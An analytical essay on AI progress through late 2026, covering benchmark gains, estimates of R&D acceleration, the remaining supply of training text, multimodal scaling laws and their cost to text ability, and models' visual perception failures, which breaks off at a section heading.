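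A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and can try another approach when one fails. This moves some of the compute from training to when the model is used. It gave developers new ways to use compute at a time when adding more to training was yielding less. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra got the same score, but Gemini wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task and GPT-6 Astra wrote 27,000.

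Scores on very hard tests rose sharply. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. On Humanity's Last Exam, the test of expert knowledge, the best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025. Anthropic reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, but that model could use tools, which may account for part of the gain.

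Models have also improved at tasks other than exams. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning more than 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

These results would be hard to explain if the abilities of leading models had levelled off by 2024. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of pretraining, because the models of 2026 also had more reinforcement learning and more time to think than those of 2024. The gains also can't be attributed to text alone, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both take in images and their developers haven't published a comparison with a text-only version.

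The tests also favour problems with definite answers. Epoch AI tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to see whether they could replace its staff, and concluded "not yet". A single round of tests can't measure how fast models are improving at such work, but it shows that near-perfect scores in mathematics don't extend to everything.

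A model that scores 97.6% on Tier 4 has almost no room to improve, so progress would seem to stop if researchers kept using that test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reach a similar conclusion in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They consider the abilities that matter for AI research harder to measure as models improve.

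### Has progress been steady or has it sped up?

Google DeepMind and METR reached different conclusions in the autumn of 2026, though about different companies. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company's internal capabilities index had been rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, and Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

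That explanation suggests additional compute still produces more capable models. Argon scored 53 points on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model from a tier above its cheaper Flash models. But Google doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of the organisational changes.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews with staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

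Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration rests partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released.

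Mowshowitz also reports that METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration. This is the most direct statement on the question from anyone with inside access, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and, METR says, most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Even a doubling of the pace wouldn't show that returns to compute have stopped diminishing. The estimates by Google and METR measure progress per year, and the resources going into each year's models have grown. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, better research methods may be making up for smaller returns from compute. The same could be happening at Google. In November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu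 as calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless the help was just enough to keep the trend steady.

### What the gains cost

The cost of the best answers gives some idea of returns among the most capable models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis compared the cost of running three leading models on its index.

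| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | About $0.74 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, launch discount | 53 | $1.99 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, standard price | 53 | $3.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 |

OpenAI's Astra scored one point more than its Sol and cost over four times as much. Claude Fable 5.2 cost even more, at $26.54 per task, though on a newer version of the index. Buyers of the top models therefore pay much more for a few extra points. But the index doesn't measure what the extra ability is worth, which may be far more than the difference in price if it lets a model finish a week's work that a cheaper model would leave half done.

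These are prices charged to customers, which include discounts and profit, so they are a poor guide to what training costs. They also compare different models at one moment, and the trend over time may be better. 80,000 Hours lists an analysis by Anders Cairns Woodruff titled "AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable". Total spending can still rise very quickly. If computing capacity doubles every seven months, each chip would have to become 3.3 times cheaper every year to keep spending level.

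### How much text is left

The best-known estimate of the supply of text comes from Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024) puts the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens. If trends continued, language models would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

The range is wide because the size of the stock of training text is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. This estimate includes only text good enough for training, allows for reusing the same text, and excludes private text such as emails.

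An earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out in 2026. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* attributes the current forecast's later date partly to new techniques that let developers use their data better and train on the same sources several times.

The earliest date in the range has now arrived, but Kimi K2 trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text, only 5% of Epoch AI's central estimate. Yann LeCun puts public text at about 30 trillion tokens, a tenth of Epoch AI's figure, and by his count Kimi K2 would already have used half. Part of the difference between the two estimates may come from Epoch AI's allowance for repetition.

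The need for text also grows more slowly than compute. Wu and colleagues estimated that the best way to use ten times the compute on their small models was to train on about 2.2 to 2.6 times as much text, depending on the method of estimation, and use the rest to make the model larger. At that rate, going from 15 trillion tokens to 300 trillion would require more than 1,000 times the compute, which would take at least six years at the present growth in capacity.

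That is a rough guide at best, because it extrapolates far from a result on small models. Developers also often overtrain a model, giving it more text than is most efficient for its training budget, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run for millions of users. Villalobos and colleagues warn that intense overtraining would bring the date forward.

A shortage of text would make returns worse than the scaling law predicts. The law assumes that developers can add fresh text as compute grows. Once they can't, they have to spend the extra compute on larger models or more passes over the same text, and a model eventually has little left to learn from text it has already seen.

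### What could replace new text

Villalobos and colleagues suggest three ways to keep improving models: training on text written by AI, learning from fields where data is plentiful, and using methods that learn more from each token. Training on the same text more than once wouldn't add much, because the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for it.

Synthetic data has the strongest record so far, at least where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning on mathematics is one form of it, since the model learns from its own solutions. Useful synthetic essays on history or ethics are much harder to produce this way, because without a check, a model may learn to repeat its own mistakes.

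Training on page images instead of parsed text would also get more out of existing documents. Photographs and films are far more plentiful, but training on them barely changed how well models predicted ordinary text in the experiments with blank padding and wordless video. By comparison, doubling the compute used to train on text removes about 13% of the reducible loss on Wu and colleagues' curve.

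Images did seem to help with spatial reasoning. But if text is running out, images and video would have to substitute for it in all subjects, including law, medicine and history, and none of these experiments found that they do.

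## How multimodal training scales, and what it costs in text ability

Developers want models that handle images and video even if that data can't make up for a shortage of text, but every image token uses compute that could have gone to text. In the most direct measurement of this tradeoff, on models with up to 3 billion active parameters, multimodal models needed 4.7% to 16.9% more compute to match a text-only model's loss, depending on how much multimodal data the researchers added. Studies conflict on whether this disadvantage disappears in larger models and on when image training should begin.

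### A 2023 prediction that competition would turn into help

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments with seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images and code. They wanted a formula for the loss of one model trained on two kinds of data, with half the tokens from each:

pair loss = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

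L₁ and L₂ are the losses of two separate models of the same size, each trained on one kind of data. N is the number of parameters and D is the total number of tokens. C is the most that combining the two kinds of data can lower the loss, and the last two terms are the increase in loss from making them compete for one network. The researchers fitted the constants separately for each pair of data types.

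The competition terms shrink as the model and its data grow, while C stays the same, so under the formula the single model eventually overtakes the average of the two separate models. For an invented pair with C = 0.10 and competition terms of 0.09 and 0.06, the single model's loss is 0.05 higher than that average. If α and β are both 0.3, ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens halve the competition terms, and the single model's loss is then 0.025 lower. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the first case competition and the second synergy. Synergy in this sense is hard to achieve because the single model trains with the same total compute as the two separate models but has only half their combined parameters.

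The researchers fitted the formula to models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens of speech and text. Competition between speech and text disappeared, as predicted, and the model did better than separate speech and text models. This is good evidence for the formula, but the test didn't include images. The formula also predicts only the average of the speech and text losses, which could improve because text helps speech, even if speech doesn't help text.

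### No crossover yet for images and text

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, carried out 268 experiments with text, images and audio, on models of up to 8.3 billion total parameters. If the training data contains only text and images and no repeats, their formula for the loss on text becomes

text loss = E + A/(N·e^(cs))^α + B/(D·e^(vs))^β

where s is the images' share of all training tokens and D is the number of text tokens. The fitted values of c and v are −0.46 and −0.558. Because both are negative, images reduce the effective size of the model and the effective amount of text. With 10% images, the model predicts text as if it had 4.5% fewer parameters and had trained on 5.4% less text. With 50% images, the reductions are 21% and 24%.

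The two terms that these reductions increase get smaller as models and datasets grow, so adding images reduces text ability less at larger scale. This part of the 2023 prediction has held up. The predicted change from competition to mutual help has not appeared for images and text, but this study couldn't have detected it, because its formula treats c and v as constants, so their signs can't change with scale. The formula was otherwise accurate, predicting eight of nine losses to within 2.6% in three further runs, including one with 12.6 billion total parameters.

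Audio had no reliable effect on text, which suggests that the 2023 speech experiment is a poor guide to images. Text helped the models understand images but interfered with generating them.

A crossover may also depend on how many training examples pair the modalities. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, kept the amount of each modality fixed and varied how many examples contained both. In one task, a model had to add a handwritten digit to a spoken one and give the last digit of the sum, so neither the image nor the sound was any use alone. The model stayed at chance until its training data contained roughly 2,900 different pairs. Adding unpaired images or recordings never helped with this task, though it did help the model identify digits when one modality was enough. These are tiny classification models, but the result is a reason to doubt that large amounts of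 unlabelled video alone will produce abilities that depend on combining video with words.

### Does vision need more data than language?

Researchers often use the IsoFLOP method to decide how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. The name means "equal numbers of operations". It works as follows:

1. Fix a compute budget C.
2. Train models of several sizes N, giving each as many tokens as the budget allows. By the formula C = 6ND, a budget of 6 × 10²⁰ operations pays for 200 billion tokens at 500 million parameters, 100 billion at 1 billion, or 50 billion at 2 billion.
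3. Plot the loss against model size. Small models lack capacity and large ones run out of data, so the points form a U-shaped curve whose lowest point gives the best size.
4. Repeat with other budgets and fit how the best size and the best number of tokens grow.

The last step gives two exponents, with N growing as C^a and D as C^b, where a + b = 1. Tong and colleagues measured text and image losses separately in ordinary dense networks, which use nearly all of their parameters for every token. They found a = 0.47 and b = 0.53 for language, and a = 0.37 and b = 0.63 for vision. With ten times the compute, the optimal number of tokens therefore grows by a factor of about 3.4 for text and 4.3 for images.

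The gap between language and vision widens as models grow. For a model with N parameters, the best number of training tokens grows as N^(b/a), which is N^1.13 for language and N^1.70 for vision. A model 100 times as large would therefore need about 180 times as much text but more than 2,500 times as much image data. Relative to a model with 1 billion parameters, the ratio of image data to text would have to be 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters and 51 times as high at a trillion, so no single model size and dataset would suit both. But the largest budget in these experiments was about 10²¹ operations, so the trillion-parameter figure is a very long extrapolation.

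Other studies don't show the same asymmetry. The table gives b, the exponent for data. Khandelwal and colleagues report the value for Shukor and colleagues' native multimodal models.

| Study | What the image-related loss measures | b for text | b for images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, dense | Generating images from noise | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | Generating images from noise | 0.59 | 0.64 |
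| Khandelwal and colleagues, mixture of experts | Predicting image codes and captions | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shukor and colleagues, dense | Predicting text in multimodal data | – | 0.47 |
| Wu and colleagues, mixture of experts | Predicting the text that accompanies images | About 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.38 |

Only Tong and colleagues' models clearly needed more data for vision than for text, and they were learning to generate images from noise. When a model only had to predict the words around an image, the best balance between model size and data was close to that for ordinary text. The greater need for data is therefore probably specific to learning to generate images from noise. The exponents for text also vary from 0.35 to 0.59, so how each study fits its curves and counts parameters matters a good deal, and comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

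If vision does need more data, reusing the same images soon adds little. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a second pass over a set of images is worth 63% of a pass over new ones, a third pass 23%, and a fifth 3%. Models trained five times on 5 billion image tokens did no better than models trained once on 15 billion unique ones. Earlier research had found that text can be repeated up to four times with little loss. The type of network may explain part of the difference, since mixture-of-experts models seem to overfit repeated text too.

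### How mixture-of-experts models ease the conflict

A mixture-of-experts model replaces its feed-forward layers with many smaller networks, called experts. A component called the router selects only a few experts to process each token. One such model from Tong and colleagues has 13.5 billion parameters but selects 16 of 256 experts for each token, so it uses only 1.5 billion parameters at a time. The compute for a token depends only on the active parameters, so developers can add experts without increasing the compute needed for training.

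This helps because language benefits more from extra parameters than vision does. Idle experts add those parameters with almost no extra compute, so more of any increase in compute can go into data, which vision needs. As the table shows, the exponent for text rose from 0.53 to 0.59 while the exponent for images barely changed, which halved the gap between them. With the new exponents, a 100-fold increase in active parameters would raise the ratio of image data to text data only about fivefold, instead of 14-fold.

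The router also learned to give many more experts to text than to images, although the training procedure encouraged it to use all experts equally. Early layers consisted mostly of text experts, and later layers had more experts for images or for both. The same experts handled an image whether the model was describing it or generating it.

Switching from a dense network to a mixture of experts lowered text perplexity from 15.06 to 12.49 and improved the generated images. But most of the text gain is unrelated to images, because extra experts improve text-only models too. At 10²¹ operations, the multimodal mixture-of-experts model was slightly worse on web text than its text-only counterpart, with a perplexity of 12.3 against 12.0. With dense networks, the multimodal model was slightly better, at 13.3 against 13.6.

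The number of experts may affect how much images reduce a model's capacity for text. Khandelwal and colleagues also used mixture-of-experts models, but with only 16 experts, two of them used for each token. Their experts didn't specialize by modality, and images still took capacity from text. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, many small experts worked better than a few large ones.

### The extra compute needed to match a text-only model

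In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu and colleagues estimated how much compute a multimodal model needs to predict text as well as a text-only one. Their models were not trained to predict images. The mixture ratio r is the number of multimodal tokens divided by the number of text tokens, so r = 0.3 means 30 multimodal tokens for every 100 text tokens.

They first fitted one curve for each mixture, relating the loss on text to the compute spent on text alone. All the curves had the same shape and the same lower limit, so adding multimodal data could only shift a curve sideways. The size of the shift, written Γ, is the text compute a mixture needs divided by what the text-only model needs. At r = 0.3, Γ was 0.899. The multimodal tokens add another 30% on top of the text compute, so the total is

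1.3 × 0.899 = 1.169

or 16.9% more than the text-only model used. The last column below takes the calculation one step further and shows how much text compute each unit of multimodal compute replaced.

| r | Γ | Total compute (text-only = 1) | Text compute replaced per unit of multimodal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 1.1 × 0.952 = 1.047 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.915 | 1.2 × 0.915 = 1.098 | 0.46 |
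| 0.3 | 0.899 | 1.3 × 0.899 = 1.169 | 0.37 |

At r = 0.3, for instance, the multimodal tokens used 0.3 × 0.899 = 0.27 units of compute and saved 0.101 units of text compute, a ratio of 0.37. Multimodal data was therefore worth between a third and a half as much as text for predicting text, and it became less valuable as the researchers added more. The benefit more likely came from the words in the captions and documents, and from the additional training steps, than from the pictures. When the same team replaced the pictures with blank padding in another experiment, the loss on ordinary text stayed the same.

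Khandelwal and colleagues' formula predicts a larger loss in text ability. At the same ratio, it implies that a model would behave as if it were 10% smaller and had trained on 12% less text. The most obvious difference is that their models had to predict image codes, which takes up capacity that Wu and colleagues' models could use for text. Nobody has tested this explanation by training otherwise identical models with and without the image loss and comparing their text ability.

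A 16.9% increase in compute is small by industry standards. If the world's computing capacity doubles every seven months, it grows by that much in less than two months. Using the extra compute on text alone would have removed only about 3% of the reducible loss, according to the curve from the padding experiment.

The estimate may fail at scale because Wu and colleagues assumed that every mixture approaches the same lowest possible loss. If multimodal data raised that limit even slightly, the compute needed to catch up would grow without end as models improved. They also used training loss instead of loss on unseen text and tested nothing above r = 0.3. They note that reaching the fitted minimum may require a different model size.

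### What the multimodal data brought in return

The models compared on benchmarks were all trained on the same amount of text, so the multimodal models used 10%, 20% or 30% more compute than the text-only ones. At 3 billion active parameters, the text-only model averaged 44.8% on 16 text benchmarks, and the multimodal models averaged 45.5%, 45.2% and 46.0%, in order of increasing compute. At 874 million, the text-only model averaged 37.3%, and the multimodal models averaged 36.9%, 37.7% and 36.7%. Neither set of results shows damage to text ability or a clear gain.

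The largest model's average score on 23 image benchmarks rose from 33.1% at r = 0.1 to 35.1% at 0.2 and 37.5% at 0.3. Most skills improved by a few points, but accuracy at reading words in photographs nearly tripled, from 13.9% to 39.7%. Showing the largest model three solved image problems before a new one raised its score by 2.4 points, while the smallest model gained nothing.

Wu and colleagues took the gain on written questions about mazes and maps as evidence of transfer. That gain varied a good deal between model sizes.

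| Active parameters | Text only (%) | r = 0.3 (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 28.2 | 27.9 | −0.3 |
| 128 million | 27.9 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| 340 million | 26.4 | 32.4 | 6.0 |
| 590 million | 29.9 | 38.9 | 9.1 |
| 874 million | 32.7 | 33.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 billion | 36.0 | 41.4 | 5.5 |

The gap peaks at 590 million parameters and almost vanishes at 874 million, so it doesn't grow steadily with size. The largest text-only model's final score was also unusually low. It had scored 40.3% one checkpoint earlier, after 225 billion tokens, which would have reduced the gap at that size to about one point. The multimodal models did better at five of the six sizes, so some benefit is likely, but these figures can't show that it grows with size.

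### When the total budget is fixed

Adding multimodal data without reducing the amount of text is a lenient test. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* includes a stricter one, in which every model trains on a trillion tokens in total, so more images mean less text. The researchers split the image tokens equally between two tasks, describing pictures and generating them.

| Share of text (%) | Text perplexity (lower is better) | Average on text tests (%) | Average on image questions (%) |
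|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.27 | 41.9 | 32.7 |
| 30 | 16.73 | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| 50 | 15.98 | 46.6 | 37.0 |
| 70 | 15.68 | 47.0 | 38.1 |
| 90 | 15.48 | 48.1 | 35.8 |

Reducing the share of text from 90% to 70% lowered scores on the text tests by about one point and raised scores on image questions by more than two. Reducing it further lowered both. A model trained on 900 billion image tokens and 100 billion text tokens answered questions about images worse than one trained with the proportions reversed. Beyond a fairly low share of images, then, adding text helped even visual understanding more than adding images did, which fits the earlier finding that language helps vision more than vision helps language.

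The kind of image training matters as well. With text at 70% of the training tokens, the best image scores came from using 25% for describing images and 5% for generating them. The researchers then trained two larger models on 2 trillion tokens each. The model with this mixture scored 54.3% on text and 43.1% on image questions, while the other, with 50% text and 25% for each kind of image training, scored 52.9% and 41.4%. The first model also generated images about as well as the second, with a fifth as many tokens used for generating them.

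### Is native training better than late fusion?

Shukor and colleagues ran the largest comparison of designs. Ma and Narayanan report that it covered 457 models, and that early fusion did better at small sizes but the designs differed little at scale. The team trained both designs from scratch, so the comparison doesn't show whether developers should finish training a language model before adding images.

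Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025), in *Should VLMs Be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, addressed that question with 300 models. To test when to add images, they took copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model saved at several points in its 4.3 trillion tokens of training. They trained each copy on 28 billion more tokens, of which 10% were captioned images, and then fine-tuned it on visual instructions. Adding images 80% of the way through training worked best, beating adding them to the finished model by an average of two percentage points across six image tasks.

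This result may have more to do with the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually, so by the end of training a model can hardly learn anything new. To add images to the finished model, Keh and colleagues had to raise the rate again, which can disrupt what the model has already learned. They didn't have to raise it when they added images 80% of the way through training.

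Keh and colleagues also found that mixing in images from the start of training lowered both text and image scores. But those models trained on only 28 billion tokens in total, while the checkpoint taken 80% of the way through pretraining had already trained on more than 3 trillion, so they are a poor test of native training.

In experiments for K2.5, Kimi trained three models on the same amount of text and the same number of image tokens, which made up a tenth of the total. One model trained on 10% images throughout, another on 20% from the halfway point, and the third on 50% during the last fifth of training.

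| Images begin | Visual knowledge | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| Halfway | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| At 80% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

Adding images early gave the best result on every measure except text reasoning, where it was 0.1 points behind. The largest difference, 4.8 points, was in visual reasoning. Even so, Kimi built K2.5 on the finished language model K2, so it added images roughly halfway through K2.5's training. This was presumably much cheaper than starting again.

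*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* offers an explanation for why starting multimodal training late might hurt. The researchers took language models that had trained on between 0 and 800 billion text tokens and trained each on the same additional 200 billion tokens, half of them from images. The feed-forward layers for images started from random values in every model. The longer a model had trained on text alone, the weaker the activity in its image layers and the less attention it gave to image tokens when describing or generating a picture, an effect the researchers call "vision laziness". A model that has learned from text that bananas are yellow can often describe a photograph of one correctly without using much of the image, so training does little to increase its use of the image, and it would then get a green banana wrong.

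Weaker activity in a layer doesn't prove that a model sees worse. The study's main performance test is also flawed. Each model trained on a trillion tokens in total, so those that started on images later received fewer image tokens, from 500 billion down to 100 billion. They would probably have done worse at vision for that reason alone. A second test, with 2 trillion tokens and equal numbers of image tokens, avoids the problem. Introducing images at the start of training instead of 60% of the way through raised the average on image questions from 40.7% to 41.4% and on text from 51.8% to 52.9%. These gains are small, and each figure comes from a single run.

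These studies differ mainly in what they held fixed:

| Comparison | Held fixed | What changed along with the timing or design | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues | Compute, with both designs trained from scratch | Whether there was a separate image encoder | About equal at scale |
| Keh and colleagues | The last 28 billion tokens | Amount of earlier text, learning rate | Images from 80% |
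| Kimi | Total text and image tokens | How concentrated the images were | Images from the start |
| *Towards Physics*, 1 trillion tokens | Total tokens | Number of image tokens | From the start for images, later for text |
| *Towards Physics*, 2 trillion tokens | Number of image tokens | How concentrated the images were | Images from the start |

The evidence favours including a modest share of images from the beginning when a developer trains a model from scratch on a fixed amount of data. Keh and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, since their models that started on images early had far less training. Their result applies better to a developer who already has a partly trained language model and can train it only a little more.

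The two comparisons with equal numbers of image tokens can't separate the effect of introducing images late from the effect of concentrating them at the end of training. To fit the same images into less time, the researchers had to make the last stage much heavier in images, which could by itself have damaged the models' text ability just before the tests. When Khandelwal and colleagues continued training a text-only model on a mixture with just 20% text, its loss on text jumped and didn't settle, whereas with 80% text it did settle. Introducing images early may therefore have produced better text scores in Kimi's experiment because it avoided this damage, without the images teaching the model anything useful for text. A text-only model trained with the same compute would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but neither Kimi's table nor the 2-trillion-token comparison includes one.

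## Which abilities depend on images, audio or video?

The perception claim is that seeing and hearing are themselves part of general intelligence. The relevant evidence is what a model can do with pictures and sound that it couldn't do with words, not its scores in text. A text-only model can't find a hairline crack in a photograph of a weld, however well it reasons. The leading models of late 2026 can do many such tasks, and some score higher than people at operating desktop software, but they still fail many visual puzzles that people find easy. Few of the abilities that depend on pictures or sound have any measured effect on how well a model reasons in text.

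### Some visual questions don't need the picture

A good score on a test with pictures doesn't prove that a model can see. If a question asks how many layers the Earth has, a model can answer from memory and ignore the diagram.

Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, measured how much this matters on 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. They ran each one in four ways, keeping the answer options in place:

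1. The right image with the right question.
2. A random image from another item with the right question.
3. The right image with a random question from another item.
4. A random image with a random question.

The fourth run shows how well a model does by guessing. The contribution of the question alone is then

question alone = accuracy in run 2 − accuracy in run 4

If a model scores 45% with the wrong images and 27% with everything shuffled, the question and its options contribute 18 points on their own. Run 3 gives the image's contribution in the same way. Madaan and colleagues used random images instead of blank ones because a blank image is unlike a model's usual input and can make the model behave unpredictably.

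The table gives some of the results. The answers are majority votes among three models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Material | What the model had | Points above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | School science diagrams | Question only | 34.9 |
| GQA | Everyday photographs | Question only | 26 |
| ScienceQA | School science and other subjects | Question only | 17.5 |
| TextVQA | Writing in photographs | Question only | 12.2 |
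| ChartQA | Charts | Question only | 11.7 |
| MMMU | University exam problems | Question only | 11.4 |
| MMBench | Twenty general visual skills | Image only | 41 |

The MMBench result shows a less obvious shortcut, which is to answer from the image and the options without the question. In one example, a model was given an image of two animals, with the original question replaced by an irrelevant one about where a giraffe was. The options were kinds of relationship between species, and the model chose "symbiotic", the correct answer to the original question. Only four of the 23 benchmarks required both the image and the question. Two of these, POPE and MME, include questions with opposite answers about the same image, so a model that doesn't use both inputs does no better than chance.

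Larger models didn't reliably depend less on these shortcuts. On MMMU, the 34-billion-parameter model scored higher overall and also gained more from the question alone and from the image alone. A rising score on such a test may therefore reflect more knowledge, better guessing from the options or better vision. The three models date from 2024, but Madaan and colleagues found similar shortcut use in Qwen3-VL, from late 2025.

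### Puzzles that people find easy

Newer tests are designed to rule out these shortcuts. Each item in *HumanSightBench* (2026) had to be solvable by people, have one correct answer, require the picture and be hard to guess from the text. The table shows the scores of the two best models in November 2026. An item counts as solved if any of three attempts is correct.

| Category | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Qwen-3.8-Max (%) |
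|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination | 83.4 | – |
| Structured visual perception | 82.5 | 73.1 |
| Semantic recognition | 66.7 | 70.1 |
| Reading text in images | 58.0 | 62.7 |
| Grounding | 31.7 | 31.1 |
| Overall | 65.6 | 63.9 |

Grounding usually means finding the part of an image that a description refers to. Both models failed more than two-thirds of the grounding items, even with three attempts. Yet GPT-6 Astra solves almost all of the hardest problems in FrontierMath. This is good evidence that mathematical reasoning and ordinary visual skill are separate abilities.

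*GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether a model can combine local cues into a whole. Two people and three models answered the same 60 questions. The people averaged 66.7%, while Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30.0%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.3% and GPT-5.5 18.3%. Two people are a very small comparison group, and none of the three models was among the strongest by the time the results appeared. The difference varied widely by task. In one family of puzzles, people scored 88.6% and the best model 17.5%, but in another, people scored 71.4% and the best model 88.2%.

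That last result suggests a problem with tests such as *HumanSightBench*, which includes only items that people can solve and so leaves out any visual task at which models do better. The test shows that models lack some human visual abilities, but it can't show whose vision is better overall.

AI vision has improved unevenly during 2026. Around the start of the year, the best model scored 49.7% on BabyVision, a set of 388 visual puzzles that need little language, while adults averaged 94.1%. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that no model correctly answered more than 20.5% of the questions about counting stacked blocks, while people got them all right. On a task of following lines through crossings, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% and most other models scored zero. Later models do better on some other tests, but their scores still vary by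 skill. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) lists PerceptionBench results in which GPT-5.6 Sol got 76.7% of questions about location right and 55.5% of those about depth.

### Recognising something and marking its edges

A model can name an object without knowing exactly where it ends. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can locate such boundaries by making them draw. The model looks at an image, zooming in on any part, and writes a program that draws the answer, such as the outline of every cell in a microscope picture. The program then runs on a computer that has no access to the image, so it can't run an edge detector or measure the pixels, and the model has to rely on what it saw.

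The 54 tasks include finding object boundaries, separating shadows from surfaces, following movement and guessing the shape of a room behind its furniture. Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each scored 60.2, a difference well within the margin of error. The next-best model, Qwen3.8-Max, scored 37.8. Tang and colleagues didn't test people, so the scores don't show how the models compare with them.

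All ten models were better at broad features than at exact shapes, scoring 14 to 36 points higher on the broad features within the same tasks. On a picture of tissue, for instance, the three top-scoring models traced all 11 glands, while Qwen drew 12 straight strips. The models had particular trouble with real photographs. Gemini scored 73.8 on computer-generated images and 40.8 on real ones, and Claude scored 72.4 and 25.4, although the two sets also contained different tasks.

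Specialised networks can still be far better than general models. At outlining blood vessels in the retina, a network trained for the task and given the pixels directly scored 97.5, while the best general model scored 18.8. A hospital that needed these outlines would use the specialised network, or let a general model call it. The test excludes such tools because it measures what the model itself perceives, so low scores don't mean that a model with tools can't do the job.

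Gemini 4 Argon did at least as well here as Claude Opus 5.5, though it scored eight points lower on Artificial Analysis's October index, which covers mostly text-based work. This again suggests that visual ability and reasoning in text can develop separately.

### Why a model may miss what it was shown

Some failures arise when an image is converted into tokens for the language model. *ResVision* (AllSpark team, 2026) examined this in Qwen3.8, whose image encoder produces one token for each area of 32 × 32 pixels. In one photograph, a shoe with four white stripes is 63 pixels wide, or about two tokens, and the model counts three stripes. When the researchers enlarge the photograph to four times its width, the shoe spans eight tokens and the model counts four. Enlarging adds no information, since every stripe was already visible in the original.

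The encoder loses much of any pattern that repeats more often than about every 42 pixels. But fine detail isn't the only problem. The researchers placed between six and 20 clear shapes in a row covered by ten tokens. A simple classifier could read the right number from those tokens every time, so the encoder had preserved it. The language model did much worse:

| Shapes in the row | Language model's accuracy |
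|---|---|
| 6 or 8 | 93–100% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 12, 15, 18 or 20 | 0% |

In a similar test, the model's attention moved about one token for each number it counted, then got stuck near the end of the row. The model seems to keep count by moving from one token to the next, which works only when there are more tokens than objects.

A wrong answer about a picture doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks knowledge of the physical world. A model that miscounts objects, for example, may have the count in its input but no good way to retrieve it. However, choosing a better image size raised the average scores of four models on 29 benchmarks by only 0.7 to 2.7 points, so most of their mistakes must have other causes.

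### Do computer agents need to see the screen?

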